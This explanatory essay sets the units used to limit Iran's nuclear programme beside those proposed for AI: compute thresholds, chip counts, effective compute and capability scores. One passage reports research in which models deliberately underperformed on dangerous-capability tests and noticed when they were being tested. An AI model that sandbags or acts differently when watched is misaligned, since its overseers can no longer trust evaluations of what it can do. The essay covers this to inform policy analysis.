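Between 3.6 and 5, the rule was in effect a ceiling on separative work, because the number of machines would change every eight months to offset any change in measured performance. Above 5, the number stopped falling, so any further improvement would raise total separative work. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that this gave Iran a reason to aim for a better machine.

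In 1929, British and American admirals failed to agree on an exchange rate like this for cruisers, whose value in battle was a matter of judgment. Centrifuges were easier to compare because they all do the same job, and inspectors could measure how much of it each one did.

### Breakout time

American officials cared less about any single ceiling than about breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted it to be at least a year for at least ten years, so that other governments would have time to respond. Breakout time does not appear in Annex I, but a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks.

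Leaving aside the time needed to prepare the machines, the relationship is:

breakout time = separative work still to do ÷ (number of machines × work per machine per year)

A stockpile shortens breakout because some of the work is already done. Suppose that the permitted machines and stockpile would give Iran a breakout time of exactly 12 months:

| Change | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Twice as many IR-1s | 6 months |
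| The same number of machines, each doing five times the work | 2.4 months |
| A better stockpile, which halves the work still to do | 6 months |
| All of these together | 0.6 months, or about 18 days |

Each ceiling therefore depended on the others. The stockpile limit also needed a limit on enrichment level, because more of the work of reaching weapons grade has already been done on a kilogram of more highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about nine tenths of the effort of reaching 90 per cent. Before the interim agreement, Iran had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent and was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Its estimated breakout time was two to three months.

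The parties could have written the limit in months, but they would have had to agree on every assumption behind the calculation. Published estimates varied with these assumptions. The official figure of 12 months assumed that Iran would not bring its stored IR-2ms back into use. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran probably would, and that breakout would then take seven months. The Washington Institute calculated that 6,500 IR-1s would need about nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight with 500 kg of low-enriched gas in stock.

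Estimates diverged further once Iran began using newer machines, whose performance outsiders knew less well. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months for February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The Arms Control Association estimated three to six months for that June. It attributed such differences to assumptions about how well the newer machines worked, how quickly Iran could rearrange its equipment, how many machines would fail and how much material it would waste.

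Some analysts rejected the one-bomb standard. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from a think tank critical of the American approach, argued that one bomb's worth of uranium would be of little use to a country that had never tested a weapon. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, agreed that Iran was unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) assumed an arsenal of at least five bombs, which lengthens the estimated breakout time even if Iran's program is unchanged.

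Breakout time was also based on Iran using its declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A ceiling on the machines at Natanz could not prevent that, so the deal relied on tracing what a secret plant would need. According to USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), the main text of the agreement, inspectors would monitor key centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25.

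### The argument over expiry dates

Critics objected most to what would happen after the first decade. Albright (2015), the head of the Institute for Science and International Security, warned the Senate a few weeks before the final deal that limits lasting 10 to 15 years could leave Iran with more advanced machines and a much shorter breakout time. He doubted that Iran's neighbours would wait for this before developing their own nuclear options. The Bipartisan Policy Center predicted that Iran would have a "surge capacity" because it could start making IR-6s and IR-8s after year eight. But Annex I limited production to 200 of each type a year and required them to be built without a vital part until after year ten, so Iran would have had at most about 400 unfinished machines of each type when the ceiling expired.

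The long-term plan gave the critics better evidence. It would have raised capacity from about 5,060 units of separative work a year to about 12,500 by January 2029. The Institute for Science and International Security had expected breakout to take six months by then, but lowered its estimate to four months after seeing the plan.

Defenders replied that the deal was never meant to make breakout impossible. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* says the goal was to make breakout harder and less attractive. It adds that inspectors would quickly notice any rapid expansion, because much of the monitoring would outlast the ceilings. This reasonably answers the criticism that the limits were temporary. But the document also says that limits on newer machines would hold Iran's overall capacity steady in years 11 to 13, which the unpublished plan contradicts.

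### After the American withdrawal

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying. From July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding one limit after another. In January 2020 Iran announced that its programme no longer faced "any operational restrictions", as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring that the deal required.

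| | The deal's limit | June 2020 | Before the strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 5,060 IR-1s enriching | more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred newer machines | above the limit |
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Stockpile | 300 kg | 1,088 kg at 2 to 4.5 per cent | included 184.1 kg at up to 20 per cent and 440.9 kg at up to 60 per cent |
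| Estimated breakout time | about 12 months | 3 to 6 months | "probably less than one week" |

The last estimate, from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, weakens the critics' case, because Iran reached this position before any of the main ceilings was due to expire, and even the critics' estimate for 2029 was four months. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept to the deal if the United States had stayed in.

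By then, returning to the original limits would no longer have restored a one-year breakout time. State Department officials said the breakout time would have risen but stayed below a year, because Iran's engineers had learned to run better machines. The strongest reason for limiting research in the first place was that Iran could put centrifuges back into storage and ship uranium abroad, but could not give up what its engineers had learned.

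### Strikes, sanctions and missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. That August, Britain, France and Germany started the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which returned in late September over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, and a memorandum signed in June halted it.

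After the strikes, Iran's stockpile became more important to count than its centrifuges. Iran had few or no working centrifuges at its declared plants, and American and Iranian officials said it had not resumed enrichment. But it still had a stockpile of uranium for which most of the enrichment work was already done. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) therefore warns against judging a new agreement by the 2015 limits.

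Negotiators have since discussed several units. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) lists enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of sites and snap inspections. The memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* objects that Iran could still break out much faster from large quantities enriched to, say, 5 per cent than from natural uranium.

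The memorandum also committed Iran to maintain the "status quo" of its programme during the talks. In *The Nuclear Question*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Dolzikova finds the phrase odd because inspectors would first have to establish what the status quo was. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes from almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran that precise limits work better than vague ones, even when the precise limits are more permissive.

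American demands remained vague in the autumn. Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity (Bogage, *In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*, 2026). He might have been dropping an earlier demand for zero enrichment or describing a first step towards it; Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) did not establish which. A reduction also has to be measured from a baseline, and with the main plants in ruins, nobody had published an agreed one.

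On 12 November 2026, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. Nine days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over the stockpile.

Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA did not know exactly where a fourth enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had declared the plant the day before the first strikes. The agency believes that much of the most highly enriched uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts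 Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the agency had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance and asked to enter and take an inventory.

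## 2023–2026: Counting AI by operations and by chips

The main units proposed for limiting AI resemble those in the Iran deal. Arithmetic operations measure the work of training an AI model, as separative work measures the effort of enriching uranium. Chips perform the training, as centrifuges perform the enrichment.

The operation usually counted is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the number of operations used in training to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is then like the car's speed.

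A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It begins with pre-training on a very large body of text or other data, and post-training then refines the model. An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training and running models, and most proposals use Nvidia's H100 as the standard.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Developers normally estimate their operations instead of counting them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

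operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The other method uses the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend part of the time waiting for data.

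One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. At 50 per cent utilisation, 100 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would together do about 4.9 × 10^16 operations per second and finish in 17.6 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips, the time and the utilisation could calculate the same total without seeing the model.

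The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the main threshold in EU law.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first rule in force to use such a threshold. California, New York and the EU have since written their own:

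| Rule | Operations | Duties above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Publish safety and transparency documents | In force |
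| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California's | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

New York's original bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law uses California's definition. It places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

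None of these laws limits the size of the models anyone may train. Under the EU's law, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to be among the most capable. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. Such a threshold can be fairly rough, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some testing and paperwork, whereas a ceiling would prevent the developer from making the model at all.

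The EU already faces calls to raise its threshold of 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising it to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, but that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

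### A ceiling of 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. It believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit each training run:

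| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Forbidden |

The post-training limit also covers further training of models that predate the agreement, but people could keep using those models, however many operations had gone into them. Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, describes the monitoring. Before a run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer would hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. If the inspectors did not reply or ask for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The agency could also allow exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

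The ceiling applies to each run, so a country could carry out as many permitted runs as it liked. Like the naval treaty of 1936, the draft therefore avoids arguments over ratios between countries. But a ceiling below the size of the runs that leading companies already carry out restricts the leading country most, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement.

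MIRI would ideally limit what models can do, but its researchers explain in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. That number is also roughly related to ability and closely related to cost, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered other hardware measures, such as how fast chips can read memory or exchange data. They thought these were useful for examining a system more closely, but too complicated and variable to serve as the main limit.

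The draft's thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the ceiling. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. One reader commented under MIRI's post that the proposal might meet resistance because the ceiling was far below the point at which existing laws place special requirements on a model, but thought that regulators' retreat from some of their own rules might make people want a stricter halt. Comparing the ceiling with existing laws understates the gap, because those laws only impose duties. MIRI would begin monitoring at 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

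MIRI answers that nobody knows how many operations would produce superintelligence, so the limit should leave a wide margin. It also expects more efficient training methods to make a run of 10^24 operations more dangerous by the time any treaty takes effect. These are good reasons for a low ceiling if one shares MIRI's view of the danger, but they don't address another reader's objection. That reader thought that superintelligence might take only 10^20 operations, which one H100 could perform in about a day, and that no treaty should depend on enforcing a limit that low. MIRI concedes that a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, and that it gave this difference little weight.

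### Sixteen chips for 730 days

The draft tries to make small violations slow. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. MIRI says that a cluster of this size would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, but gives neither the number format nor the utilisation. The result depends on both, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic:

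| Format and utilisation | Days to 10^22 | Days to 10^23 | Days to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 100 per cent | 7.3 | 73 | 731 |
| 16-bit, 50 per cent | 14.6 | 146 | 1,463 |
| 8-bit, 100 per cent | 3.7 | 37 | 366 |
| 8-bit, 50 per cent | 7.3 | 73 | 731 |

MIRI's figure fits either 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, which no real cluster sustains, or 8-bit arithmetic at half speed. The figure is sound if it assumes the second, which is more likely because Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation in their cost estimates.

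Capping clusters at this size would do much less to prevent breaches of the draft's other limits. Such a cluster could pass 10^22 operations, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week, and the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days. Someone retraining a powerful older model would not need to reach 10^24. MIRI also admits that clusters of 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

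### Chips as a unit

A treaty that counts chips needs a common unit for fast and slow ones. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Any chip that could train or run AI models counts according to its speed, so they don't have to define exactly what an AI chip is.

American export rules use a related measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

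TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bits in each number

For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring twice as high just because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

A chip's memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips matter as well as its arithmetic speed. The first version of the export rules, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and data exchange. Nvidia responded by selling two chips in China, the A800 and later the H800, that kept their arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test. MIRI's draft guards against a different substitution by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. If a chip had the memory of an H100 but a quarter of its speed, a speed limit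 alone would allow 64 of them in an unmonitored cluster, but the memory limit would allow only 16.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration came close to setting national ceilings on chips. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion let close allies buy freely and largely shut out China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries could each import 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027, and could qualify for more. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count toward this allowance. Thirty such buyers could have brought in 51,000 in one year, more than the three-year allowance.

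The countries concerned had not agreed to these caps. The United States could impose them because its companies designed most of the world's AI chips. The caps covered only new shipments, so chips that a country already had, or bought from other suppliers, did not count. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody learned whether officials could have kept an accurate count.

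### What belongs in the total

Naval designers moved weight into categories that standard displacement excluded, and AI developers could likewise move operations into categories that a compute count excludes. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count everything they spend on developing a system, with a few exceptions, whereas the Commission's guidelines count less.

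Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters, using text written by its own larger model. This is called distillation, and the larger model is the teacher. The company then improves the new model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6, the approximations that *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses for reinforcement learning. The teacher has 200 billion parameters:

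| Work | Operations | Updates to the new model only | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | counts | counts | counts |
| Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens, of which the company uses a tenth | 4 × 10^23 | no | counts | counts |
| New model writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 10^23 | no | counts | counts |
| New model learns from a tenth of them | 0.6 × 10^23 | counts | counts | counts |
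| Teacher's original training | 5 × 10^25 | no | no | counts |
| Total | | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1.26 × 10^24 | 5.13 × 10^25 |

This model would be legal under MIRI's ceiling by the narrowest count but would exceed it by the Commission's count. It would also be five times over the EU's threshold by the broadest count.

The Commission counts text that a company generates and then discards, because the company had to generate all of it to select the best. It excludes synthetic data that anyone can download, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A company could exploit this by publishing its own data shortly before using it. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but suggest counting anything the developer itself released within about six months before starting work on the model.

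Distillation makes the largest difference. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting the compute used to train the teacher model, but the final version excludes it. The exclusion is convenient because one teacher may help train dozens of models, but it lets a company transfer much of the benefit of a huge training run to a model with a small official total. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar weakness, because existing models remain legal to use and a developer could distil one into a new model within the ceiling. The treaty's technical body would have to prevent this by keeping distillation off its list of approved training methods.

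Reinforcement learning used to matter less to the compute count. In the earlier paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) thought that including post-training would make only a small difference, because pre-training was so much larger. On hard problems, though, a model may need many attempts for each success. If it needs 50, it must generate 50 sets of text before it learns from one. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including the failed attempts. It does not require companies to count the training of separate models that only score the attempts.

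The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, while MIRI's draft uses the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit format would count as 1.2 × 10^24 under MIRI's draft and exceed the ceiling. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would not lower a developer's count under either rule.

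Training totals leave out most of the computation a model does after its release. Newer models can do better by using many more operations on a single answer, and Erben and colleagues cite this as one reason training computation has become a weaker guide to ability. The same operation may count if its output becomes training data, but not if the output goes to a customer. MIRI's draft does not cap computation after release either, but its chip limit puts the larger clusters in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running approved ones.

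A developer might also divide one large run into several smaller ones. The EU threshold is cumulative, and a company that merges separately trained models must add up the computation used to train all of them. Casper and colleagues treat formally cooperating companies as a single developer. MIRI's definition of a cluster includes chips in different places that work together, and the website version bans owners from splitting up clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Dividing a run over time is harder to rule out, because the draft limits each run separately. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 would total nine times the limit for a single run. Each would need approval, so the inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse.

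### Checking the figures

Inspectors can count a finished model's parameters, but they need records to learn how many tokens it was trained on and how much work the developer discarded. Casper and colleagues want developers to submit an itemized account, with evidence for each estimate and exclusion. They also suggest a separate threshold for cost, since a developer can spend heavily on human-written training data without using any computation, or use a lot of computation to generate data cheaply by machine.

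Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both the estimate from model size and the one from hardware. Suppose the company in the Commission's example declared 7.5 × 10^22 operations, but had run its 100 H100s for 60 days instead of 17.6. At 50 per cent utilisation, the chips would have done about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. Either the company used the chips very inefficiently, at about 15 per cent utilisation, or it left some operations out of its declaration. An inspector could not tell which from the comparison alone, but would know to ask about both.

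Undeclared runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, keeping a register of big clusters, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported computation. They doubt that governments could do this comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements. MIRI would combine intelligence gathering, records of chip sales and monitoring of electricity use, and would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would design the chips so that they could not exceed a set number of operations, but they acknowledge that such hardware is not ready.

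## 2024–2026: Measuring AI by effective compute and by capability

A ceiling written in operations becomes looser every year, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the operations in a training run by an efficiency factor:

effective compute = operations × efficiency factor

The factor is 1 in an agreed base year. If methods have since become three times as efficient, the factor is 3, and a run of 10^25 operations counts as 3 × 10^25. The cruiser yardstick of 1929 similarly made a ton of new ship count for more than a ton of old ship.

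### Estimating the factor

Researchers estimate the factor by comparing models of different ages that perform equally well. If a new model matches last year's best with a third of the operations, methods have become three times as efficient. Exact matches are rare, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines capability scores with data on the computation behind each model. It then uses statistics to separate the effects of more computation and better methods.

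In 2024 the institute's researchers estimated that the computation needed to predict text equally well had been halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to roughly a threefold gain each year. At exactly threefold, a fixed cap of 10^26 operations would after three years allow a model that once took 27 times as many, or 2.7 × 10^27. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^24. The two ends of the range give very different caps:

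| Operations needed halve every | Efficiency gain over three years | Cap that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

Later estimates are even further apart. Some calculations based on benchmark scores give a gain of 16- to 26-fold a year. These are probably too high, because developers tune newer models to well-known tests, test questions leak into training data, and newer models have received extra reasoning training. But if 16-fold were right, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10^22 within three years, close to the level at which monitoring would start under MIRI's draft treaty.

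A single efficiency factor may not fit runs of every size. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their tests of the main innovations on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. A factor measured on the largest runs would therefore overstate what a small run can achieve.

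*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far fewer. They included models that advanced the frontier. The California and New York laws apply only above 10^26, and Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25. Its chief science officer thought that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 in any single run, though it would still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

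### Who would have to agree on the factor

Every party to a treaty based on effective compute would have to accept the conversion factor and each revision of it. If the ceiling were 10^26 effective operations and the agreed factor were 27, everyone could use 3.7 × 10^24 real operations. Two laboratories that used this full allowance would report the same number, but one with methods three years out of date would end up with a model at 1/27 of the ceiling, and one with a secret method twice as good as the best public one would end up at twice the ceiling.

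Giving each developer its own factor would be fairer, but someone would have to examine its methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests what such an examination might involve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusual access to the company and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Similarly, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's explanation that human researchers were responsible for the jump but that the details were "research-sensitive".

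An inspector could see such methods in confidence, but rival governments would have to take the resulting factor on trust. They would have reason to doubt it, because a developer could use more compute under the ceiling by making its methods look worse than they are.

These problems matter less inside a single company. Early safety policies used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase and OpenAI's after every twofold increase, while Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. A wrong estimate of effective compute would have made a test early or late, but no competitor had to accept the estimate. Anthropic's policy also suggested estimating effective compute from how well a model predicts text, a quantity OpenAI later proposed to limit directly.

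### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers and governments can also run dangerous-capability tests, for example to check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests track the danger better than operation counts do, since a harmless model passes however much computation went into it.

A test only establishes the least that a model can do. Testers may lack the time or access to get its best performance. Some developers have let outside testers turn down a model's safety filters, while others have given them little more access than an ordinary customer. Users may later find better instructions or connect the model to useful tools, and further training can also change the result. According to figures in 机器之心's report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well before reinforcement learning, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on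 Anthropic's capability index.

A ceiling on capability would give developers a reason to want their models to do badly on tests. Today they usually want high scores, and the familiar way to cheat is to train a model on the test questions. Under a ceiling, a developer could train a model to fail. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to score poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while performing normally on general tests. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic audited four recent Claude models, and the most capable, Fable 5.2, showed the most awareness of being tested.

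### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks. Most stop being useful within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so the highest meaningful score is about 93 per cent. A treaty limit written in MMLU points could no longer tell leading models apart.

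The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because the method estimates C from whichever benchmarks a model has been tested on, analysts can add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy.

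On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In its data to August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranks first at 162.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro is next at 161.7. A ceiling of 162 would ban Fable 5 and allow GPT-5.5 Pro, although their scores differ by much less than the uncertainty in either. At 14 points a year, the interval for Fable 5 covers more than five months of progress.

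Anthropic's version of the index gives Fable 5 169.9, more than seven points above Epoch AI's figure. The two versions agree closely on several older models, including o1 (142.5 and 142.7) and GPT-4.5 (137 and 137.6). Anthropic uses some different benchmarks and tests its own models in their best internal configuration. Negotiators would need counting rules for the choice of benchmarks, the tools a model may use and the computation it may use for each answer, because together such choices can apparently shift a score by the equivalent of half a year of progress.

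The index can rank models fairly well, but a rise from 160 to 170 may matter much more than one from 130 to 140, or much less.

### The length of task a model can complete

Hours are easier to understand than index points. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes successfully half the time. The website Ftrain quotes Anthropic's summary that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of nearly five hours. METR's margin of error ran from under two hours to over twenty. By summer 2026, the best model on Epoch AI's index was more than 12 points ahead of Opus 4.5, so the best time horizon is almost certainly much longer now.

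A model's time horizon does not show how long it works on its own. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes, partly because users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, an essay critical of the measure, points out that the longer tasks also need more specialised knowledge. A model could therefore improve its time horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at long tasks in general.

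Even so, the time horizon and the combined index have moved broadly together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that both accelerated during 2024, with the index rising 90 per cent faster than before and the time horizon 40 per cent faster. A ceiling in hours would be expensive to check, however. To enforce a limit of 100 hours, testers would need tasks that take people more than two working weeks, and would first have to pay people to do them.

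### Predicting capability before training

All these scores describe a model that already exists, which is why MIRI prefers to limit computing operations. Developers can answer that they can forecast a model's performance by training a series of smaller models, plotting how performance improves with computation, and extending the curve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. Developers can also pause a large training run at intervals to test the unfinished model.

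Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text more reliably than they can forecast its particular abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects reactions to OpenAI's data. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, observes that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which level of text prediction. A developer might know exactly how well a new model will predict text and still not know whether it will be able to design a weapon.

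### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed text prediction as a measure that developers could share. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and perplexity is another way of writing it:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

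perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens in the test text. If a model gives every actual token a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

OpenAI publishes the loss under the name log-perplexity, measured on its own unpublished code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model that scored 0.76.

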